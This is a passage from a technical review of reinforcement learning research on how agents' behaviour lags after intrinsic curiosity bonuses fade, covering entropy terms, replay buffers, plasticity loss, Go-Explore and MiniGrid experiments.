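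*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses this trap. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the ordinary gradient first moved towards a nearly deterministic but inferior policy and took over 7,000 iterations to escape. A badly initialised run in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) spent about eight million iterations near such a policy. Mei and Osband propose weighting each term of the update by a function of the action's advantage and improbability, so that rare harmful actions count for little. They prove that, in the limit where the update ignores such actions, escape time grows only logarithmically with the ratio between the two actions' probabilities. The proof covers policies with separate logits for each state. They also give a counterexample in which states share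 parameters, as in a neural network, but the method still recovered faster than the ordinary gradient in an image-classification test with a shared network.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) removes the factor π(a), which gives the last column of the table. Its motivating example is a guessing game against an opponent that plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. With the ordinary softmax gradient, regret (the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight) grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Adding a third action that always loses made regret grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, an older algorithm that adds up each action's past payoffs, had constant regret.

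Hennes and colleagues also reversed the reward function in three small card games every 330,000 learning iterations and continued training from the existing policy network. Their method converged faster than the softmax gradient in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium. This resembles the situation of an agent whose bonus has gone, except that a reversed reward punishes the old behaviour instead of just no longer rewarding it. They recommend exploration driven by intrinsic motivation as a setting for future research.

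Leaving out π(a) shortens the lag but doesn't eliminate it. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) reports that Hedge also slowed down markedly after a change in a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 iterations, because its accumulated totals still centred on the old solution. If all rewards are zero, every advantage is zero with or without π(a).

### Entropy terms and rescaled rewards

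Most practical systems add other terms to the gradient, and these can determine what happens once the bonus is gone. A common one is an entropy term, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. In the two-action example, an entropy term with weight τ acts like an extra reward of τ times the logit gap for the less likely action. With τ = 0.01 and a gap of 3, this extra reward is 0.03, about a third of the task reward in the example.

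Entropy therefore weakens a habit even without reward. With τ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, about 6,800 expected updates reduce the gap from 3 to 0.5 and the probability of going left from 95% to 62%. A larger entropy weight works faster. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, convergence from a bad starting point took eight million iterations without entropy and was much faster with a weight of 0.2.

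The habit gives way to random action, since a policy has the highest entropy when it chooses actions uniformly. In a small maze, a randomly moving agent may still visit nearly every state. A researcher who measures only coverage could mistake this for lingering curiosity, although the entropy term has already removed the directed exploration that the bonus had trained.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, work out how strong the entropy term should be when the best policy keeps changing. In their simplified model, the cost in each round is

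C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

where ξ measures how far the best policy has just moved, λ is the entropy weight and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If λ is too small, the learner clings to the old solution. If it is too large, the learner acts more randomly than it needs to. The best λ is proportional to the square root of ξ, so a change four times as large calls for twice the entropy. Their practical version estimates the drift from the critic's prediction errors, and across 12 tasks it sped up recovery after abrupt changes to goals or physics.

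A fading bonus is difficult for such a schedule to handle. The bonus may decline smoothly for most of training without changing the best policy, then cross a threshold at which the best policy changes suddenly. In the maze, that threshold is a bonus of about 0.57 at the dead end. A schedule that raises entropy only when it detects drift has to detect that change while the reward itself is barely moving. Wang and colleagues regard the two tools as complementary, since curiosity rewards change which states the agent prefers and the entropy weight changes how random its behaviour is overall.

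Some systems, such as RND, rescale the bonus before the policy receives it. The policy may then seem to lag behind the raw bonus, even though it is responding correctly to the larger, rescaled one.

Many policy-gradient implementations normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by a thousandth then changes nothing, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero. An agent that trains on curiosity alone would learn as strongly from bonuses of 0.002 and 0.001 as from 2 and 1, provided that the differences stand out from the noise. If there is also a sizable task reward, it dominates the standard deviation and the fading bonus stays small.

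Dividing by the standard deviation also speeds up the unlearning of habits. In the two-action example, the gap then closes at 0.43η when the odds are 95 to 5 and at 1η when they are even, so the strong habit is now only 2.4 times slower to unlearn than a weak one. These rates no longer depend on the reward of 0.1. But when the rewards are all zero, the only differences left in the batch are the critic's errors, and normalisation scales them up to the size that real reward differences would have. The policy then wanders, even though the expected gradient may be zero.

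Adam, the optimiser that trains most deep networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the update insensitive to the gradient's overall scale. The comparison between 0.009η and 0.05η therefore holds for plain gradient steps, but Adam narrows the difference when gradients are weak everywhere. If the gradient is weak at one junction and strong in thousands of other states, that junction still has little influence on how a shared network changes.

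### Old bonuses in the replay buffer

Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each record normally holds the state, the action, the next state and the reward received at the time. This is harmless for a task reward that never changes, but an intrinsic bonus does change, so the buffer fills with bonuses that the agent could no longer receive.

After 10,000 visits to one state, the count bonus 1/√N is 0.01. If the buffer holds all of those visits, the average bonus in it is nearly 0.02, almost twice the current bonus. For the faster-falling bonus 1/N, the average is about 0.001 and the current bonus is 0.0001, a tenfold difference. Extra updates on the same records don't help, because they only fit the outdated average more closely. If a designer switches the bonus off, it takes a million new steps to replace all the old bonuses in a million-step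 buffer.

*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem along with the bias that the bonus itself introduces. The test world was a 40-by-40 grid with the start in the lower left corner, a single goal in the upper right, and a bonus of 1/√N for each state and action. Every learner started with 20 episodes recorded from a skilled policy, so none had to find the goal by luck.

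Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, quickly converged on the best route and then walked to the goal in each episode. With the bonus added, the same algorithm kept exploring new states at a slow, steady rate, and its performance on the task suffered. Whitney and colleagues attribute this to bias, arguing that a policy trained on the sum of the task reward and the bonus is wrong for the task as long as the bonus is above zero.

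The grid has 6,400 combinations of square and move, and the shortest route from start to goal takes 78 moves. If the skilled episodes took shortest routes, all 20 together could have covered at most 1,560 combinations. That would leave over three quarters of the grid's bonuses untouched, so the agent was still earning plenty of reward for exploring. Outdated rewards in the buffer may also have kept it exploring, since the conventional agent stored its bonuses at collection time. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the remaining bonuses. Either way, the bonus was far from saturated, so this result isn't evidence that exploration continues after saturation.

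Their other grid experiment gives better evidence of lag. They removed the goal and compared how fast three agents covered the grid. An agent trained on the bonus covered it much faster than one that moved at random. A third agent, with the same kind of bonus but a learner that adapted more quickly, was faster still. Their explanation is that the slower learner tends to work out which state is currently the most novel, go there, and stay for the whole episode, even though the novelty wears off within a few steps.

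So a policy that lags behind its bonus can explore less. While parts of the environment are still new, the agent heads for places that were new some time ago, and coverage falls. The lag looks like extra exploration only near the end, when no new places are left and the agent still makes its old detours. A researcher who sees a saturated bonus and low coverage therefore can't conclude that the policy has caught up with the bonus.

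In the adaptation scheme, the learner recalculates the bonus whenever it draws a record from the buffer, so updates never use the old value. It makes two updates per environment step, with a learning rate ten times that of the task learner. It also treats rarely tried actions as if they led to a whole episode of novelty, and this optimism shrinks as the count rises. Because these changes were tested together, the grid test can't show how much of the improvement came from recalculating the bonus alone.

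Whitney and colleagues then separate the policies. Their full method, DEEP, trains a task policy on the task reward and an exploration policy on the bonus, using the same stored experience for both. To choose an action during training, the system draws 64 candidates from the task policy and picks one with probabilities set by the exploration policy. At test time, the task policy acts alone. Schäfer and colleagues proposed the same separation for Hallway. In the grid with a goal, DEEP's task policy converged as fast as plain Double DQN, while the agent explored far more during training than the conventional bonus agent did.

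The next experiments used soft actor-critic, an algorithm with a built-in entropy term, on four simulated control tasks, including a walking robot and a ball-in-cup toy. Adding the bonus in the usual way significantly harmed performance on two tasks and made no difference on the other two. On harder versions of the tasks, with restricted starting positions and sparser rewards, it improved performance on two and harmed it on two. DEEP did at least as well as plain soft actor-critic on all eight.

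A further test shows that separate value estimates are not always enough. Whitney and colleagues trained one value function for the task and another for the bonus, but trained a single policy on their sum, and this never did better than the conventional bonus agent. Morere and Ramos got good results from two value tables because their agent picks its action directly from Q + κU, so a change in κ alters behaviour at the next step. In soft actor-critic, the policy is a separate network, so changing the relative weight of the two value functions does not affect the policy until further training updates that network.

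### Replanning against the current bonus

An agent that plans can avoid most of these delays. Suppose the maze agent has an accurate map and works out the best route under the current bonus before each move. On the first move after the dead end's bonus drops from 1 to 0, it heads for the exit. It has no stored preference for the left arm to unlearn, however strongly it favored that arm before. If the exit gives no reward either, all routes tie and the agent's tie-breaking rule determines where it goes.

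EMU-Q, which Morere and Ramos built on their two value functions, can keep exploration values fairly current without a map. Its bonus reflects how uncertain the agent is about its action values. At the end of each episode, the algorithm recalculates the bonus for every stored transition and then repeats its value updates until the estimates stop changing. The exploration values should therefore be no more than about one episode out of date, as far as the model can represent them.

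An agent that plans can still be slow to adjust when its intrinsic reward vanishes. If it looks only a few steps ahead, it usually relies on a learned value estimate for everything beyond that, and the estimate can be stale in the ways described above. The novelty model may also be slow to lower the bonus for a place that has become familiar. In that case the agent is responding to a bonus it still receives, and the delay is between its experience and the change in reward.

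### Networks that lose the ability to change

The calculations so far assume that a late update works as well as an early one, which is often false for neural networks. A network's ability to fit new data or respond to new learning signals can decline, which *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), following earlier work, calls plasticity loss. If a network has lost plasticity by the time the bonus runs out, the lag could be much longer than the one calculated from the step size, and extra training might not remove it.

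Reinforcement learning seems prone to plasticity loss even when the task stays the same. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats each round of training as a new optimisation problem that starts from the last solution, because the data and targets shift as the policy improves. *Plasticine* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for plasticity, reports that plasticity loss gets worse as the environment becomes less stationary. A bonus that declines throughout training also changes the targets, and it tends to reach zero late, when the network has already been through many of these rounds.

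*AltNet* (2025) lists several things that tend to accompany plasticity loss, including inactive neurons, growing weights and changes in the curvature of the loss function, but says that nobody has identified the underlying mechanism. High value estimates may contribute. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* cites a finding that training a network on targets with a large offset from zero causes particularly severe plasticity loss. A small bonus on every step can produce such targets, as with the 0.1 per bump that added up to a value of 10.

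Grieco and colleagues connect plasticity directly to exploration by studying PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, in robots with continuous actions. The policy network outputs an average action, and the system adds random noise with standard deviation σ, which tends to shrink during training. They prove, under stated conditions, that as σ shrinks, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ². A nearly deterministic policy of this kind has trouble adapting because its gradients are too large for stable learning, unlike the softmax policy, whose gradients are too small.

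Grieco and colleagues ran their main test on a simulated four-legged robot, with floor friction that changed at random every two million steps. Standard PPO collapsed after about four million steps. Reducing the learning rate in line with σ², where σ is the policy's noise level, prevented the collapse, but rewards stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. One of those methods penalized large weights, which also kept σ from shrinking so far. When they gave standard PPO the same schedule of σ without the penalty, it performed about equally well. They conclude that the noise level alone can explain the penalty's benefit.

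They then trained a robot arm to reach for targets, locked one of its joints and continued training. Resetting σ once to its initial value of 1 let the policy solve the altered task within 100 iterations. With no reset and an entropy weight of 0.01 or less, it adapted much more slowly. They also tested one policy per method on a real arm, with 50 targets each. The policy trained with the reset averaged a score of 0.045, and the others scored around −0.01.

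These experiments make it plausible that a policy left nearly deterministic by months of curiosity training would be slow to drop its old routes, and that added noise would help it do so. But the experiments changed only friction and a joint, and the task reward still distinguished good actions from bad ones. An agent with no task reward loses that distinction when its bonus saturates. Resetting σ would make the agent try other actions, but those actions would earn no more reward than the old ones.

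## What agents do as their curiosity reward drains away

When curiosity is an agent's only reward, nothing else in training favours one action over another, so the effects of a falling bonus should be easy to see. Researchers have trained such agents on simulated robots and dozens of video games and described how their behaviour changed during training. However, none of the studies below plotted the bonus until it was flat and then reported what the agent did next. Mostly, they show the bonus falling while the environment still contains something new.

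### A robot arm that moves on

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained two simulated robots on a curiosity reward alone. JACO, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, worked in a bin with sloping walls that held a red cube and a blue cube. The other robot, OP3, is a humanoid with 20 joints. Each trained for 100,000 episodes, which lasted 20 seconds for the arm and up to 10 seconds for the humanoid.

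Their system, SelMo, runs two learning processes side by side. The robot acts under its current policy, and the system stores the results in a buffer as trajectories of 50 steps. A world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, draws 64 trajectories at a time. It gives every step a reward and then trains on the same batch:

r = tanh(10 · (predicted next state − actual next state)²)

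The tanh function keeps the reward below 1. For small errors, the reward is nearly proportional to the squared error, so a squared error of 0.01 gives a reward of about 0.1 and one of 0.0001 gives about 0.001. SelMo stores the labelled trajectories in a second buffer, which the policy learns from, and doesn't recalculate their rewards. The buffer holds up to 50,000 trajectories and discards the oldest first, so it can contain rewards from about 780 successive versions of the world model. A behaviour that has just become predictable therefore keeps earning reward for a while.

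The arm soon began pushing both cubes around, then learned to push a cube up a sloping wall to make it easier to pick up. After about 15,000 episodes it favoured the red cube and had its first sustained period of lifting it. By 25,000 it could pick up a cube without using the slope. From about 40,000 it carried cubes out of the workspace and moved them over long distances, at a lower height than before. At around 70,000 it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both cubes at once.

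The OP3 robot spent its first 2,000 or so episodes learning to stay upright, since an episode ended early if it was about to fall. It then stumbled forwards and backwards, and after about 30,000 episodes it swung its arms to take bigger steps. At around 40,000 it balanced on one foot and learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led to sitting down. It tried various exercises on the ground before returning to walking at about 55,000, now with quick turns and safe backward leaps.

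Groth and colleagues call these behaviours "not persistent" in their summary on DeepMind's website. As the arm keeps lifting the red cube, the curiosity reward for lifting shrinks. The policy then shifts towards a behaviour that earns more reward, such as carrying the cube away, and the new behaviour overwrites the old one.

The researchers partly measured this disappearance by saving a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and scoring it on reaching and lifting for the arm, and on walking for the humanoid. They found sustained lifting between 20,000 and 35,000 episodes, after which the arm moved on to other behaviours. They didn't plot the curiosity reward, so its role in ending each behaviour is inferred from how SelMo works. The inference is plausible, but ordinary drift in the network could also explain some of the change. Each timeline follows a single training run, although the researchers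 report that varied behaviours emerged consistently on both robots.

Groth and colleagues trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five frozen snapshots from the curiosity run as ready-made skills. They picked the snapshots at random from either the first, second or third 10,000 episodes. Snapshots from the second and third periods sped up learning considerably, with results comparable to those of a system with hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

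A skill that further curiosity training would have overwritten was still useful in a frozen copy of the policy. The test doesn't show what remains late in a run, because even its "late" snapshots come from the first third of training. Nobody tested how much of the lifting skill the policy from episode 100,000 retained.

### Where the search comes from

Each robot had one behaviour at a time, which changed slowly over thousands of episodes. The policy received the current state and had no memory of earlier episodes, so it could not work out which behaviours were still new. Training caused the changes. As the world model learned to predict a behaviour, the reward for it fell, and the updates moved the policy towards a different one. If Groth and colleagues had stopped the updates at episode 25,000, the arm would presumably have kept lifting cubes for as long as they ran it.

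In SelMo, the robot keeps searching, although no particular behaviour lasts. This is not evidence of a learned drive to explore, because the search seems to depend on continued policy updates and the differences in reward that guide them. Without those differences, the updates would not push the robot towards another behaviour.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a simplified case of this switching, in which a learner chooses among four activities by how fast its predictions improve. The learner ignores one activity that is already predictable and one that is too hard to learn to predict. It practises whichever of the other two brings faster progress until that progress levels off, then switches to the remaining one. If nothing else changes, progress on that activity will level off too, and the learner will have no reward left.

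A robot with two cubes has far more than four things to try, and SelMo's reward may never have come close to running out. The arm was still starting new behaviours after 80,000 episodes. SelMo's world model was a small network, and if it was too small to predict every collision between fingers and cubes, some reward would have remained however long the run lasted.

A reward that has run down can also come back. After about 70,000 episodes, OP3 started to revisit earlier behaviours such as balancing, now with variations like bent knees or stretching. Groth and colleagues don't test why. The variations may have been new enough to earn reward, but the world model's predictions of balancing may also have got worse again, which would have raised the reward. The model's buffer holds 50,000 trajectories, and each new one replaces an old one at random. If a full OP3 episode fills four trajectories,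 the 30,000 episodes between the first balancing and its return supply 120,000 new ones. An old trajectory then has about a 9% chance of still being in the buffer, which leaves the model little of the old experience to train on.

### Games that keep supplying novelty

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They tracked game score, and most of the curves they show were still rising. We can learn little about saturation from these curves, because behaviour in those games was still changing and the plots don't include the bonus. The training signal may not have faded much either, since they rescaled the rewards and normalised the advantages. They also point out that game score is a loose measure of exploration, and in a few games the curious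 agents scored worse than random ones.

In some games, playing well creates new things to see. In *Breakout*, the agent bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the pattern of missing bricks gets more complicated the longer it keeps the ball in play. Losing its last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it gets more curiosity reward by staying alive. In a version of *Pong* where curiosity trained both players, the rallies grew until they reached a limit of the emulator, the software that runs the game. The background then began to change colour at random and the game stopped responding to the players, so the experiment could no longer test late behaviour.

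One of their tests did run long enough to show a change of behaviour. They put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, plus a task reward of 1 for reaching a goal at the far end. The television drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. A bonus that never drains therefore doesn't always keep an agent from its task, though this is weak evidence about agents with no task reward.

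*Montezuma's Revenge* gives a clearer case of a behaviour that fades. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on the game for about two billion frames with the RND bonus and no task reward. The game score rose at first but did not stay high. The researchers explain that the agent scored best when it interacted with certain objects, and that it had no incentive to continue once those interactions became repetitive. One run still visited 21 of the first level's 24 rooms during training. The loss of skill resembles the loss of the arm's lifting, though the bonus and learning algorithm were different.

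"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports that the choice between a curiosity bonus that stops at "game over" and one that continues past it mattered less once the task reward was added. The paper suggests that the task reward preserves useful behaviours. If so, an agent can keep a behaviour it discovered through curiosity after the bonus fades, as long as another reward starts to reinforce it.

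### Losing the way back

Exploration can also stall while plenty of bonus remains. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*. They observe that intrinsic reward is "nearly always a consumable resource" and give the example of an agent that begins every episode between two mazes. By chance it enters the west maze and follows the bonus halfway through. Random actions then take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it keeps exploring that maze until it has covered all of it. By then, the first half of the west maze is familiar and offers almost no bonus. The network has probably also forgotten the route, because training on the east maze changed the same weights. The unexplored half still has its full bonus, but the agent is unlikely to reach it.

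Suppose each maze is a corridor of 40 squares, with a count bonus of 1/√N and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent has visited the first 20 squares in the west and all 40 in the east 10,000 times each, so each of those squares pays 0.01. Walking west to the end is then worth about 1.16, and walking east about 0.10. The abandoned maze still offers a much larger total bonus, and a planner with an accurate map would go there at once. Even a simple table of action values might bring the agent back, since its entries for the west would stay high while the agent was away. Stale values like these cause wasted visits when a bonus has gone, but they would be useful here because the bonus remains.

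Detachment could therefore be mistaken for saturation, because the agent collects almost no bonus and its coverage stops growing, as it would if there were nothing left to find.

Ecoffet and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis, and they label the two-maze case hypothetical. They also argue that the obvious remedies have drawbacks, since slowly restoring the bonus could start the same cycle again, and a replay buffer would have to be very large to keep data about an abandoned frontier until the agent needed it.

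Their remedy is Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns there without exploring on the way, and explores from that point. The first version returned by restoring a saved state of the game, and it relied on a deterministic version of the game during training. Without game-specific knowledge, it averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 11,500 for the best curiosity methods at the time. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) also tested a version in which a trained policy makes the return trip and the game stays random throughout. With some built-in knowledge of the game, this version averaged 97,728 points.

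Those scores are strong evidence that remembering places and returning to them helps, but weaker evidence for detachment, because Go-Explore changes several things at once. It is also designed to prevent derailment, where the random actions an agent adds for exploration knock it off a long, precise route. Neither paper's main comparisons measure how much bonus remained at an abandoned frontier or whether an agent had forgotten the way there. The later paper still presents both problems as hypotheses.

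The Go-Explore paper includes one direct comparison with a curiosity method. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The comparison agent used PPO with a count bonus, based on the same division of the world into cells that Go-Explore used. In 40 runs of two billion frames each, it never earned the task reward. Halfway through, it had found only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore had found in 20 million frames. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, which put many cells out of reach. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment, so the failure isn't a measured case of detachment.

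These runs may still have come closer to saturating the bonus than any of the others. The arm earned a bonus of 1/√n the first time it entered a cell in an episode, where n was the number of episodes in which it had entered that cell. Episodes lasted at most 300 steps. If a frame is one step, two billion frames make at least 6.7 million episodes, and the bonus for a cell that the arm entered in every episode would have fallen below 0.0004 by the end. The paper doesn't describe how the arm moved at that point, which would be very informative. It reports how many cells the arm found and whether it earned the task reward.

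### Dancing with skulls

In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues describe the late behaviour of agents that received the task reward as well as the curiosity reward. Once an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!* and titled their account "dancing with skulls".

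They suggest that the agent does this because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in its past experience. The predictor network has had little training on these states, so they still produce a bonus. If this is right, the agent dances because some intrinsic reward remains.

The circumstances fit that explanation. When the agent can't reach any more task reward, a small bonus is enough to make one action better than another. The agent also loses little by dying, because it has already collected the points it can get and its intrinsic return continues past "game over".

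Leftover habit is hard to rule out as an explanation. The agent probably had to learn to jump over skulls and time the laser gates to reach its rewards, and a policy with no better option might just repeat those moves. But habit alone doesn't easily explain why the agent would stay with several different hazards after it no longer needed to pass them. Remaining curiosity reward seems more likely, though the evidence comes from watching agents play. Burda and colleagues don't report how often the agent stayed with hazards or how much bonus it earned there compared with standing somewhere safe.

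They could also have tested their explanation. If an agent jumps over the same skull every episode, skulls fill the recent experience that the predictor trains on. The bonus should then fall and the dance should eventually stop, unless small differences in timing and position keep producing images that the predictor gets wrong. If the dance continued after the bonus at the skull had fallen as low as the bonus on a safe ledge, habit would be the better explanation.

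## How much exploration remains in agents that also have a task

A task reward should remove leftover exploration. Once the bonus is gone, any detour delays the task reward and scores worse than the direct route, so training should favor the direct route. Researchers can measure how much exploration remains by training some agents with a bonus and some without, then comparing where they go late in training. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes et al., 2025) made this comparison in MiniGrid, a suite of small grid worlds. The agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 squares and doesn't know its own position. It earns a reward only when it finishes the task, and the reward is larger if it finishes sooner.

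### Comparing agents square by square

The experiments used five maps. Empty is a bare room of 14 by 14 squares with the goal always in the bottom right corner. In the small and large versions of DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. FourRooms has four connected rooms, with random starting and goal positions. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one.

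On each map, the baseline agents trained with PPO and no intrinsic reward. Other agents received the count bonus 1/√N, the ICM prediction error, or a "max entropy" reward for choosing actions more randomly. The last doesn't depend on novelty, so it doesn't fade as the map becomes familiar. Each intrinsic reward also had a version with Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a correction meant to stop the bonus from changing which policies are best for the task. Each combination had ten runs.

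The researchers saved each agent's network 5% of the way through training and again at the end. They ran the saved policies for 5,000 steps on one fixed map and drew heatmaps of where the agents spent their time. They also ran the final policies on ten random versions of each map and calculated how far each differed from the baseline:

D = (1/5,000) · Σ |S(i, j) − S′(i, j)|

Here S(i, j) and S′(i, j) are the numbers of steps that the two agents spent on square (i, j). D is 0 if they divided their time between squares in the same way and 2 if they had no squares in common. Half of D is the share of time that one agent spent in different places from the other. The table gives the average D for each type of agent on the four maps with reported values.

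| Map | Count | Count + GRM | Max entropy | Max entropy + GRM | ICM | ICM + GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (small) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Empty | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

By this measure, the agents with the count bonus spent 20% to 31% of their time in different places from the baseline. Their heatmaps suggest that some of this difference was exploration. On the small DoorKey map, they approached the key from several sides, most often from the left, which takes one extra move. They also kept visiting the edges of the map. On RedBlueDoors, they learned to go to both doors but still explored the middle room. On Empty, they mostly used the same routes as the baseline and occasionally one through the middle.

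Late exploration is also clearest in Empty, where the agents with intrinsic rewards covered more of the map than the baseline, but mostly late in training, after they had found the best policy. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that agents with a count bonus remain more likely to stray from familiar routes even late in training. They describe ICM's effect as milder, with less exploration both early and late.

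FourRooms is harder to interpret because the goal moves and the agent can see only part of a room, so even a perfect agent would look into some rooms that turned out to be empty. The baseline agents also searched within rooms, and coverage was similar for every method. The count agents scored slightly worse than the baseline, which could mean that they searched too much or searched badly.

### How much of the difference comes from the bonus

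A large divergence from the baseline can mean that an agent did better, because the baseline was imperfect. The baseline failed to learn the task in two of ten runs on both the small DoorKey map and RedBlueDoors. On Empty, where every turn uses a step, it made unnecessary turns and took the bottom route more often than the count agents did. The max-entropy agents with GRM followed the best route there and had a divergence of 0.78.

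The RedBlueDoors row also suggests that much of the divergence is unrelated to the intrinsic reward. The researchers tuned the reward's weight separately for each map and chose 0.000001 for both max entropy and ICM on RedBlueDoors. With six actions, the entropy of a choice is at most 1.79, so the max-entropy agents received an intrinsic reward of less than 0.000002 per step. At the discount factor of 0.99, even an endless stream of such rewards is worth less than 0.0002, while the task reward is close to 1. Yet the max-entropy agents diverged from the baseline by 0.99, and the ICM agents by 0.77.

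Rewards that small can hardly have affected the final policies, unless the software rescaled them before the policy learned from them. More probably, agents with different random seeds learned different routes, and some runs failed. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report the divergence between separate baseline runs, which would show how large these differences are without a bonus. Lacking that comparison, the divergence of 0.50 for the count agents on the same map is weak evidence that the bonus had a lasting effect.

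The researchers acknowledge a different weakness in the heatmaps. They have to interpret the maps by eye, and the maps don't show the order of the moves, so an agent that systematically checks each corner can produce the same map as one that occasionally takes a random step.

### Had the count bonus run out?

The paper reports task return and coverage during training but not the size of the bonus, so the bonus has to be estimated from the length of the runs. The paper gives that length as 20.48 million frames in one place, 10 million in another and 2 million in a third. Its settings of 16 copies of the environment, 128 frames per round and 1,000 rounds give a total of 2.05 million frames.

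The discrepancy affects how much of the bonus remains. Suppose an agent's experience is spread evenly over 1,000 distinct views. After 2.05 million frames, the count bonus for each view is about 0.022, and receiving it at every step adds up to 2.2 at a discount factor of 0.99. After 20.48 million frames, the bonus is 0.007 and the total is 0.7. The bonus had a weight of 1 on the small DoorKey map, FourRooms and RedBlueDoors, so unless the software rescaled it, it could still have made detours worthwhile at the end of training. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the visits to the edges of the DoorKey map may be reward hacking, in which the agent pursues the bonus at the expense of the task. That explanation also assumes that the bonus is still large enough to pursue.

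On Empty, the bonus had a weight of only 0.01. The map has 196 squares and the agent can face in four directions, so there are at most 784 different views. After 2.05 million frames, the average view has come up about 2,600 times and gives a weighted bonus of 0.0002. One unnecessary turn delays a task reward of more than 0.9 by a step. This reduces its value by about 1%, which equals the bonus from about 45 average steps. Views from the middle of the room would give more because the agent sees them less often, but even a view that has come up only 100 times gives just 0.001.

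The late coverage on Empty is therefore a better candidate for residual exploration than anything on the other maps, but it may have another explanation. A PPO agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and on Empty almost any route to the goal scores above 0.9, so training puts little pressure on the policy to drop the alternatives. The researchers expect that, with enough time, agents with diminishing bonuses would end up with the same policy as agents without bonuses, but their runs were too short to test this.

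### Randomness that falls with success

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) reports the experiment that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues adapted. Kayal and colleagues ran each method five times, for 40 million frames per run, and also measured the policy's entropy. In the seven-action version of MiniGrid, entropy ranges from 0, when the agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, to 1.95, when it chooses uniformly at random.

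With a count bonus, entropy fell quickly as the agents converged on the best policy. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking bonus, and we would expect such a fall if agents stop exploring when the bonus runs out. But the agents were also earning the task reward more and more reliably, which would lower entropy by itself.

The study's experiments with image inputs suggest that success on the task mattered more. Agents trained with most methods failed on every map except Empty, and their entropy stayed high. These included agents with a count bonus that grouped similar images and counted the groups. The max-entropy agents reached the goal in several runs on DoorKey and FourRooms, and their entropy fell there, even though their intrinsic reward rewarded high entropy.

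Low entropy doesn't rule out exploration either. A policy can carry out an elaborate search and still have zero entropy if it searches in the same fixed order every episode. For example, an agent might always inspect the dead end of the maze before heading for the exit.

The other measures in the study can't show what happened late in training. Coverage is the share of squares that the agents have visited so far, so it can't fall even if they stop exploring. The heatmaps add up all visits over 10 million frames in a fixed maze, so they combine early exploration with the final routes. An agent that explored thoroughly and then stopped would produce much the same heatmap as one that kept exploring occasionally.

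With one method, DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), Kayal and colleagues did stop the intrinsic reward completely and continue training. DIAYN gives the agent one of ten skill labels at random at the start of each episode. A second network predicts the label from the agent's current state, and the agent earns more reward when the label is easier to predict. They trained agents on this reward alone for 25 million frames, then, starting from the resulting weights, on the task reward alone for another 15 million.

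The researchers were surprised to find that, with grid observations, the fine-tuned agents had the highest coverage on most maps, including DoorKey, FourRooms and RedBlueDoors. These agents no longer received intrinsic reward, while the agents they outperformed still did. This suggests that exploration can outlast its reward, but coverage counts every square visited so far, and the agents may have visited many of them soon after the switch, or even before it if the count carried over. In addition, DIAYN rewards the agent for being recognisable rather than for visiting new places.

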